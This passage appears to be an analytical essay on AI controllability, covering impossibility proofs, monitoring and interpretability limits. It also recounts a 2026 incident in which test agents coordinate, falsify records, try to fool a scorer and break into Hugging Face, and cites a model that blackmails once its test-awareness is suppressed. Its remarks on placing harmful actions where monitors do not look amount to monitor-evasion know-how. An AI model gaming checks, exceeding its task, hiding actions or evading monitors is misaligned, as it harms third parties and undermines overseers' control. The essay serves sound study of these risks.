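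*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes everything a universal computer can run, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. The paper argues that strict containment would require simulating such a program, which is infeasible in theory and in practice. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* retells the proof that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. In outline, suppose a system can harm people. Someone could instruct it to run any program and to do the harm as soon as that program stopped. A perfect test for harm would then reveal whether the program stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

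Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give a more intuitive version. Suppose a verifier could read the code of any AI system and correctly report whether the system is aligned. An adversary could then write a system that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, giving a misaligned output if the verdict is "aligned" and behaving well if it is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong either way, so a verifier that is always right cannot exist.

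These results are correct, but they rule out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. They apply equally to ordinary software, and nobody concludes from them that ordinary software is uncontrollable. An engineer may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe. A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject all the others. It will then never approve a harmful program, although it will reject many harmless ones.

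The halting problem itself provides a counterexample to premise 3. Nobody can predict in general whether a program will stop, but anyone can make one stop by having the computer count the program's steps and end it after a million. The operator then knows the program will stop, without knowing what it would have done otherwise.

Haider's conclusion is strong partly because the paper defines complete control as including the ability to predict an AI system's actions fully and to ensure it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Someone who cannot predict everything lacks complete control by definition, so premise 3 is true but not very informative. Haider also recommends giving up the pursuit of complete control and accepting safeguards with a small error rate.

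### Systems built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues respond to the impossibility result by proposing to restrict which systems people build. Developers would start with a finite set of components and operations that are proven to have the desired property and to preserve it, then build every system from those. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all guaranteed to be aligned by their construction. This reverses the usual procedure, in which developers train a system first and try to align it afterwards.

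An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always finishes. If an input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all. But even at 100 bits there are about 10^30 inputs, too many to test in practice.

Melo and colleagues suggest the more practical alternative of checking each output as it appears. Their "judge" is a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. If it returns false, the system substitutes a harmless output. Nobody has to predict what the network will produce, because nothing unacceptable gets through. Developers already do something similar when they force a network's probability estimate to lie between 0 and 1.

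Agents make this harder because they work in loops. A language model that always finishes a single answer can become part of an agent that never finishes, which leaves the judge with no final output to evaluate. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A counter could enforce this by overriding the model's output at the limit. They suggest keeping the number of final states to about 32, so that human specialists could examine each one carefully.

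These guarantees apply only to systems designed in this way from the start, which excludes an agent that runs indefinitely. If another program can restart the agent with its notes from the last session, the limit has to cover the whole series of runs, since checking each run separately would not rule out an endless series. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for running too long would reduce what a system can do, and that substitute outputs may make it less accurate. They also say that halting does not make a system aligned. It only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the system is aligned, and the answer may still take far too long to compute.

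They also assume that somebody has already written the judge, and concede that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. A judge can easily check whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but whether an email is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, so a reliable judge would have to predict some of the email's consequences. For such outputs, the problem of predicting the AI system has partly become one of predicting the effects of what it does. That may still be progress, because people can restrict the system to outputs whose effects they understand.

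### Systems that anticipate their controllers

The adversary in Melo and colleagues' proof defeats the verifier because it contains a copy of the verifier. The logistic map contains no copy of its controller, and its equation stays the same if the controller adopts a new policy or stops measuring for a while. A capable agent, by contrast, may have learned from its training data or from experience how people test and monitor AI systems. It could use that knowledge to behave well during tests, act when its operators cannot respond in time, or alter the records they rely on.

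The control of chaos is a much weaker objection to premise 3 when the system being controlled is a strategic agent. Such an agent can look for the controller's mistakes and blind spots, while a passive system runs into them only by chance.

Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions, and a monitor reviews one in ten of all the agent's actions. If the harmful actions occur at random, the monitor has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of missing them all. If the agent can tell which actions the monitor will review, it can place all 20 among the others, and the monitor will miss them all even though the rates of harm and review haven't changed.

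The difference between RandomBlue and Deep Blue also matters for control. A controller can usually treat a chaotic system's unexpected behaviour as noise and correct it. But if a strategic agent does something unexpected, it may have found a gap in the controls. Correcting that one action may not be enough, because the operators now have reason to think their other estimates are wrong as well.

The repaired argument applies only to a system that can anticipate its controllers, has some aim that they obstruct, and can act to weaken their control. A system can be intelligent without being strategic in this sense. A chess program anticipates its opponent's replies, but it has no model of the owner who might switch it off, and none of its moves could prevent that. The system's aim need not be hostile. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a few of the AI agents disguised a forbidden method to get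 it past an automated reviewer, apparently to help them score well.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) quotes the AI researchers Everitt and Hutter, who state almost exactly these conditions. They think that controlling a system more intelligent than people may be nearly impossible if the difference in intelligence is large and the system is trying to escape control. They add that people have one key advantage, which is that they design the system and so decide its goals. This advantage is less reassuring now that designers no longer expect to write the goals down. Yampolskiy also quotes Chong, a control engineer, who describes the task as "controlling controllers" and thinks it does not differ much in principle from the problems in control textbooks. Chong is right that a controller can itself be controlled, but textbook problems do not usually include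 a system that studies its controller and tries to defeat it.

People can keep control of even a strategic agent without predicting its actions. In the monitoring example, they could select actions for review at random, using a process the agent cannot observe or influence. However intelligent the agent was, it would face the same odds as the faulty program, and all 20 of its harmful actions would escape review only about 12% of the time. This works only if the monitor recognises harmful actions when it reviews them and if discovering one of the 20 is soon enough to keep control.

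People can also keep control by giving themselves a large enough advantage. One commenter in the pinball discussion argued that an infinitely intelligent Go player, limited to making moves on the board, would still lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people who are not worried about AI are giving AI systems as many stones as they can. The first commenter has a point that such an advantage is possible, but developers are likely to keep giving agents more tools and permissions, since these usually make them more useful.

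An agent's ability to anticipate people has limits too. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that if human behaviour is chaotic, not even a superintelligence could reliably predict what a particular person will do in the long run. It rejects the strongest version of this idea, because some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. These limits offer only modest protection, because the agent could control people without detailed long-range predictions, just as people can control a chaotic system without them. It could watch how people react and adjust its behaviour. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a capable system asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that doesn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

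Premise 3 therefore holds only in a conditional form. People cannot reliably control an agent that can anticipate their controls and tends to work against them, unless they can predict what it will be unable to do. They need good reason to be confident that it cannot disable the monitor, act faster than they can respond or do serious harm before they stop it, but they don't need to know its next action.

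Emergence makes it harder to justify confidence in a control that depends on what an agent cannot do. A security team that relies on an agent being unable to find a flaw in the team's software is predicting the agent's abilities, and nobody can list all of those before training or be sure of finding them all in tests afterwards. The prediction is much safer if it rests on something that a new ability would not change, such as the absence of any connection between the agent's computer and the monitor's.

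## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI was relying on the less dependable kind of control, which works only as long as the agents cannot find a flaw in it. The agents found a flaw, and hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report in August and let three outside researchers read the agents' records. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings after six days at OpenAI.

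### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a practice program through a specific security flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The instructions ruled out every other method. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. It relied on the test environment to keep the agents off the open internet, and it intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

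ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its practice programs cannot be beaten in the specified way, though nobody intended this. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them worked out how to leave messages where other agents would find them. Its first message was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

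The agents soon learned to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent several days trying to fool this check by altering the practice programs, the scorer or the records of their own work.

The agents organised this on a large scale. METR estimates that a single agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents could pause or veto one another's plans, and at least 19 published keys for signing messages so that others could verify the sender. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the results.

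On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet. Agents began breaking into Hugging Face the next day, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained access to a limited amount of internal data.

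Many agents wrote in their reasoning (the text a model produces as it works through a problem) that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

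Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks some external process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### Whether anyone had foreseen it

The behaviour was emergent in the sense that nobody at OpenAI designed the message board or told the agents to attack another company. It was also a property of the group. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, would probably not have achieved some of what the agents achieved together. There is less reason to call the behaviour a sudden ability that came with model size, because OpenAI describes the model behind most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an already released model that accounted for about 5% of the agents.

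Calling the agents' behaviour "emergent" may understate the role of training. OpenAI says that the agents behind the July message board had been trained while an earlier board, also unintended, was in use. A researcher also told METR that agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. Some of the cooperation may therefore have been a learned habit applied in the wrong place, though METR did not investigate this.

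The general kind of conduct was foreseeable. Reward hacking was well known, and The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. OpenAI had also seen much more specific warning signs in its own systems. The table combines OpenAI's account with METR's and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

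| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared software store and scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew of and resumed the tests |
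| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 14–21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, began containing it on 20 July and announced its part on 21 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Information within the company did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting incidents, who, OpenAI says, did not know of the first message board or grasp what the messages between agents meant.

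Nobody seems to have foreseen the target, the number of agents involved or the route they would take. The route mattered because OpenAI's repair in early July depended on knowing it. The company closed the paths the agents had used and wiped their messages, but within about a day of the restart the agents had a new board and a new way out. The repair had removed particular flaws but not the tendency to look for others, which is the best support the incident gives to the argument from emergence.

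OpenAI could still have protected itself without knowing every flaw, either by keeping the tests paused until it understood the messages or by leaving more of its monitoring on. It claims in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR did not test that claim, but thinks the disabled hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI could have taken either measure without predicting each agent's next move, as long as it expected agents given impossible tasks to try any method available to them. Its own records supported that expectation from May onwards.

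The case gives little support to Premise 3, because OpenAI lost control of agents whose behaviour it could have predicted well enough to prevent most of the harm.

### How much control was lost

The incident was a loss of control under the UN panel's definition. OpenAI failed to constrain the agents from 8 July, and for eight days after the break-in began it did not know there was anything to stop. It had the power to intervene, as it had shown by taking the software store offline on 5 July, but like Wiener's operators it learned too late that it needed to. Stix and colleagues would probably class the incident as only a deviation, since a few copied repositories and a large clean-up are unlikely to have cost enough to put it in a more serious category.

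The attack did little damage, but OpenAI did not knowingly stop it. Most of the coordinators disappeared for an unexplained reason, and the victim dealt with the rest. Meanwhile, as METR notes, the agents remained active inside OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a cluster of its computers. The good outcome is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could reliably have stopped more capable or more persistent agents.

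The agents were not very determined. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, several of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one supposed that the service was overloaded. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The clearest examples of concealment involved Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious files innocent descriptions.

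Finding out what had happened was also difficult. There were over a thousand transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so METR had them read by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators say that the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents under investigation had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but successful falsification would be harder to find. A developer that has to rely on AI to find out what its own AI did therefore has a weak point in its control loop even after an incident.

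### Whether the case is typical

One incident cannot show how often agents behave like this. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the message board, so most took no part. But nearly all of those that had been on the board for some hours joined the attack. The rate of misbehaviour therefore depended heavily on what an agent encountered, which is a problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time.

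In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of 122 runs. Because it reported the total number of runs, we can calculate a rate of about 8%. That is too frequent to dismiss as a freak event, but a brief check would not reliably find it. At that rate, someone who examined five runs would have roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

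Counts of public reports are harder to interpret. The Loss of Control Observatory counted over 300 reports in July 2026, nearly double June's total. Misbehaviour may have increased, but the count also rises when more people use agents and when more of them think a strange result is worth reporting. Hugging Face and OpenAI made their announcements in the second half of July, and the publicity could have produced some of the increase. We can't calculate a rate from these counts without knowing how many tasks agents carried out each month.

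Controlled studies should be able to provide better evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 of them in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The studies examined eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control, such as strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. For each study and property, three of the reviewers judged whether the study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They decided each score by majority vote.

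They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Six of the eight properties received the same label. The evidence was contradictory on autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. For situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the evidence pointed slightly against plausibility. No study scored well on whether its findings would hold in real use, mostly because the experiments were artificial or prompted the model heavily.

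Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their verdict does not cover the 2026 incidents. They also chose influential studies, which tend to have striking results, and still reached a weak verdict. The Hugging Face case fills part of the gap they identify, since nobody set it up to provoke misbehaviour and the victim was a real company. It is strong evidence of reward hacking and some evidence of deception. It is poor evidence of self-preservation, because agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, and some handed their notes to a successor.

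In their review, Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as developers no longer being able to "reliably predict or steer" a system, and they infer that people cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict. This bears directly on premise 3. Under that definition, emergence can amount to loss of control before anything has gone wrong. The review's ratings do not depend on the inference, but a reader who takes "weakly plausible" as support for the whole argument would be assuming one of its premises.

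The other large study tries to predict which models will misbehave. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models, three of them also in a version that does not reason at length before answering. They used 29 sets of tasks to score each model from 0 to 1 on three factors: motives that conflict with what people want, the capability to do harm, and the evasion of monitoring. The overall score is the product

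loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

Multiplying the three factors means that a model with a very low score on any one of them gets a low total, however high the others are. It also makes the totals look small, since a model that scored 0.5 on all three would get only 0.125. The observed range of 0.06 to 0.17 therefore does not mean a 6 to 17% chance of anything.

To check the score, Huang and colleagues tested the models in 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only if the model carried out the harmful objective and a monitoring AI model did not detect it. Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was 0.84 for model averages and 0.57 for individual scenarios, where the score accounts for about a third of the variation. Capability alone did not explain the ranking, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively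 rarely.

These results count against premise 2, at least for broad tendencies, because short, simple tests gave useful information about behaviour in longer and more complicated tasks. The tests also helped with correction. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on its worst motives and told the monitor which forms of evasion to expect, which reduced the failure rate, but only from 32% to 22%.

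The simulations are the study's main weakness. The same team built each scenario from the properties that the score measures, so a fairly strong correlation is not surprising. In at least one scenario, the instructions tell the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious code before deleting the original. A model that does so is following a harmful instruction, which is dangerous but is not emergent misbehaviour. ExploitGym's instructions, by contrast, prohibited the shortcuts that the agents took.

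### Rogue agents or badly built tests

Russell's view that people are already losing control fits the Hugging Face case well, since the agents acted for days without their developer knowing. But he and his critics disagree more about what caused these events than about what happened, and so they disagree about what the events imply for the future.

METR's later reading of the agents' reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion that they may not have regarded their work as cheating. Agents often noted that they had permission to attack only the practice program, and METR found no case in which one concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right that it had no destructive intent.

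A better objection concerns the language people use. "Rogue" suggests an agent that has turned against its makers to pursue its own ends, but these agents were trying to get a passing score, as their makers had told them to. Wiener's bottle factory also pursued the goal it was given, though its owner had not prohibited what it did. Uuk and colleagues cite a warning by Summerfield and others that research on scheming AI may repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when researchers credited apes with more language than they had. The agents wrote about altruism, sacrifice and gut feelings, but models trained on human writing would be likely to use such words whether or not anything corresponded to them. That is a good reason to distrust claims about what the agents felt, but it doesn't change the fact that Hugging Face lost data.

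Critics also point to the conditions of the test. OpenAI stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards of its public products and that it never intended to release the main model. METR agrees that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the subject of the test led them towards hacking. Better tests would very probably have prevented this attack. On this reading, the incident shows careless engineering and is weak evidence about whether anyone can control AI.

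The events of May are the main difficulty for that explanation. The first agent known to have attacked OpenAI's software store had not been asked to hack anything. It was filling in a spreadsheet whose instructions referred to online documents, which it could not open because it had no internet access. A few days later, another agent could not reach a protein database it needed, and left a note asking other agents to upload the database. Developers can remove impossible tasks from a hacking test, but broken links and missing files are common in ordinary office work.

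## How much understanding control needs, and how much can be had

A better understanding of its agents' messages would probably have helped OpenAI prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The first supplement to the argument from emergence is the much stronger claim that full understanding of a system would restore control but may be impossible. This is a problem for control only if control requires full or nearly full understanding.

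### Making a whirlpool and controlling it

In *Emergence and Control*, meanderingmoose argues that people need to understand much less to create an intelligent system than to control it. Anyone can make a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river, but controlling it is harder because its behaviour depends in complicated ways on the shape of the rock and the speed and depth of the water. Similarly, AI developers know how to connect artificial neurons and update the connections, and the network's abilities emerge through training. They cannot write "do no harm to humans" into the network, because they don't know how it represents harm or humans, and those representations change as it learns. The post concludes that people will have to govern AI indirectly, through rewards and punishments, much as the law governs people.

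Such a gap clearly exists, since developers can train a model and then find tendencies nobody foresaw. But the post also claims that partial control is as hard as total control. It argues that keeping a whirlpool 3 cm wide would require modelling its complete behaviour, because all the parts affect one another. If that were true in general, even modest control of AI would require nearly full understanding.

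It isn't true of whirlpools if someone can measure the width and adjust the flow with a gate. Suppose they guess that one turn of the gate changes the width by 1 cm. When the whirlpool is half a centimetre too wide, they close the gate by half a turn and measure again. If one turn really changes the width by g cm, each adjustment multiplies the error by (1 − g).

| True effect of one turn (g) | Error at the start | After one adjustment | After four adjustments |
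|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.2 cm | 0.01 cm |
| 1.5 cm | 0.5 cm | −0.25 cm | 0.03 cm |
| 2.5 cm | 0.5 cm | −0.75 cm | 2.5 cm |
| −0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.75 cm | 2.5 cm |

The method works whenever the true effect is in the expected direction and less than twice the guess. The operator needs a rough idea of one effect but doesn't need to know the rest of the physics. According to the post, external methods offer some control, but it is inexact. In the first row, the remaining error is about a tenth of a millimetre.

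In the last two rows, the operator understands too little, so each correction makes the error worse. Similarly, when researchers tried to correct a misaligned model by removing an internal pattern taken from the wrong copy of the model, the misalignment increased.

### The good regulator theorem

A theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) seems to support the view that control requires understanding. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, although people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

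One of Conant and Ashby's examples is an airport. The system is everything outside the control tower, such as the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and the regulator is the tower. The state of the system and the tower's action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

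where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

The proof has two steps. First, the best regulator never chooses at random between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the airport has two equally common states. In one, flights always leave on time. In the other, the tower tosses a coin to choose between an action that makes them leave on time and one that makes them late. Flights then leave on time 75% of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the tower always chooses the first action, the entropy falls to zero. In general, shifting probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy, so a regulator that chooses at random in this way can't be the best.

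Second, if several actions in a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby call the resulting mapping from states to actions a "model".

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post that repairs the argument, points out that in the proof the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Even a regulator that copied the state to its output would count as a model, and so would an off switch that somebody always pulls, because it assigns the same action to every state. The measure of success, low entropy in the outcomes, is also odd, since an airport where every plane crashed would have an entropy of zero.

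Conant and Ashby accept that a regulator may be equally successful without being a model, though they consider such regulators unnecessarily complex. They also say that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", so a regulator could contain a model without its makers knowing how the model works. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial-life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They keep part of the original idea, but as a claim about how an observer can interpret a successful agent. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* complains that people have used the 1970 paper to support sweeping claims, including some about how to make an ethical superintelligence.

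The paper's distinction between regulation by error and regulation by cause is more useful here. A cow regulates its temperature by error when its blood cools and a centre in its brain then makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. It regulates by cause when nerves in its skin detect a stream of icy air, and its temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation by error always leaves some variation, while regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. Similarly, correcting an AI system after it misbehaves doesn't prevent the harm from the first mistake. To prevent that harm, people need information about what will cause it, which may mean looking inside the model or reading its reasoning before it acts.

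The repaired theorem gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model in the ordinary sense. Suppose the regulator receives information in stages and must make the best possible decisions while storing as little as it can. Suppose also that information it receives later may require it to solve any of many different problems. What it stores must then be equivalent to the probability of every possible state of the system, given what it has observed.

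Someone who wanted the best possible result from a general-purpose agent in every situation would be close to meeting these conditions. If they only wanted to keep the agent off the internet, they would face a single problem, known in advance, and would need to know far less about the agent.

### Medicines that work before anyone knows why

Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London uses such cases to argue that carefully testing whether a system works can matter more than explaining how it works. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain accepts that going without an explanation can be reasonable, but he calls the missing explanations "intellectual debt" (*Intellectual Debt*, 2019) and worries about what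 happens as this debt accumulates and unexplained systems begin to interact.

Testing can justify confidence without an explanation. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to 3,000 tasks that an AI agent completes without incident. But it holds only if the cases are independent and future cases resemble them.

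Both assumptions are safer for drugs than for AI models. Aspirin stays the same, while developers replace or retrain their models every few months, and a new version may fail where the old one worked. A patient's reaction to a drug also rarely depends on what other patients are doing, whereas OpenAI's agents influenced one another.

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but internal patterns associated with the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, the model threatened blackmail some of the time.

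Anthropic concludes only that the original good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Switching off the patterns could have changed more than the model's suspicion. Still, the experiment worked roughly like blinding in a drug trial, where patients don't know which treatment they are receiving. The researchers couldn't explain the whole model, but they understood enough to find that the ordinary test had been too reassuring.

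So the drug comparison supports relying on tests without full understanding, provided that people understand enough to judge whether the tests resemble real use.

### Whether anyone could understand a powerful system completely

Some obstacles to full understanding are practical and might disappear with more time or better tools. Others come from the limits of human comprehension, when a correct explanation exists but is too long or difficult for anyone to follow. A limit in principle would be stronger than either, because no method could produce the required kind of explanation.

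Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for limits of the last two kinds. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation of some decisions. He is writing about a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains, and he accepts that simple systems in restricted domains can be fully explainable.

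He gives the example of a neural network that decides on a loan using 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and every weight in the network is accurate but useless. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

This dilemma faces anyone who wants to know everything about the decision, but a bank's regulator may want to know only whether the applicant's sex made a difference. The bank can change that one entry, run the network again and see whether the decision changes. The answer is yes or no, and it is accurate for that change to that application. It would not show whether another entry, such as occupation, was standing in for sex, but the regulator could test for that separately.

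Yampolskiy's argument from principle compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing any information. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten every N-bit string. He infers that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the complete model. The counting is correct, but it applies equally to photographs and English text, which compress well because they are far from random. The existence of incompressible strings doesn't show that an AI system's important decisions are among them. Unlike lossless compression, an explanation can also leave out whatever is irrelevant to the question.

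Whether neural networks have short descriptions, which Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence in the strict sense, is therefore something to investigate.

The argument about human comprehension is more persuasive. Yampolskiy compares the problem to explaining birth to small children, whom adults tell that a stork brings babies. He expects a superintelligence to find it at least as hard to explain some of its decisions to the cleverest person. He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it cannot fully understand a mind with many more. That would follow if understanding a thing meant copying each of its states, but physicists understand a good deal about gases without tracking the molecules.

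People can also check explanations they cannot take in. In another of Yampolskiy's examples, a chess program's explanation for sacrificing its queen is that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, the proof contains 3^11 lines of play, or about 177,000. Nobody would want to read them all, but a person can understand a short program that checks every one. This works because chess has exact rules for checkmate, whereas there is no comparable program for checking that a business plan is harmless.

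Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could give people convincing false explanations suited to their abilities. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who fears that people who cannot understand an AI's thoughts will be unable to work out the effects of conflicts between its interests and theirs. The risk of false explanations is a good reason not to depend on a system's own account of itself, but it matters less if people can examine the system independently or have confined it so that its reasons make little difference.

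### The cost of finding a circuit

Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard circuits are to find. One version of the problem is to find a circuit, no larger than a set size, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. The search can be enormous, since there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten neurons out of 1,000.

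Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the problem are NP-hard. No known method can solve an NP-hard problem in a manageable time for every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists think none ever will. Many approximate versions are also hard, and making the network shallower does not necessarily help.

Some less ambitious questions are easy to answer. If a researcher switches off a network's neurons one after another, in any order, until none is left, the behaviour is present at the start and absent at the end, so at some point switching off one more neuron must break it. By repeatedly halving the range, the researcher can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The neurons still on just before that point form a circuit that can produce the behaviour and contains one neuron it cannot do without. The circuit may also contain many neurons that do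 nothing useful, so it is a poor explanation, but the researcher knows which neuron to switch off to break it.

How much a circuit helps researchers control a model depends on the type of circuit. A sufficient circuit can produce a behaviour by itself, but if the network contains a second sufficient circuit, disabling the first will leave the behaviour intact. To remove a dangerous ability, researchers need to find neurons that every sufficient circuit shares, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. They also distinguish local circuits, which match the network on known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all possible inputs. A local circuit that seems to explain a behaviour completely may therefore fail to match the network on a new input.

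These proofs concern the worst case and a fairly simple type of network. Planners often find good solutions to NP-hard scheduling problems, because the problems they meet in practice are easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues reply that so little is known about interpretability problems that the worst case is the right place to start, and that researchers have already run into similar difficulties in experiments. Their results are strong evidence against a quick general method for interpreting networks, but they do not rule out understanding a particular network.

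Current methods may also be unreliable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which one method produced markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Several algorithms can also pass the same causal test perfectly for one network, in which case the test cannot show which of them the network uses. This is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network works, but it matters less to someone who only needs to predict or change the behaviour, if all the candidates give the same result in the cases that matter. *Certified Circuits* and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) try to replace rules of thumb with mathematical guarantees.

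### What researchers can read inside a model

The simplest way to look for a piece of information in a model is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the model's internal activity. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers copy internal activity from one run into another. For example, they might record the activity while the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then insert part of it while the model processes one about the Colosseum. If the model then places the Colosseum in Paris, the inserted activity helped cause that answer.

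Such methods have explained some striking changes. Kendiukhov describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The improvement coincided with the formation of "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. So an ability that appears suddenly may have a mechanism people can understand.

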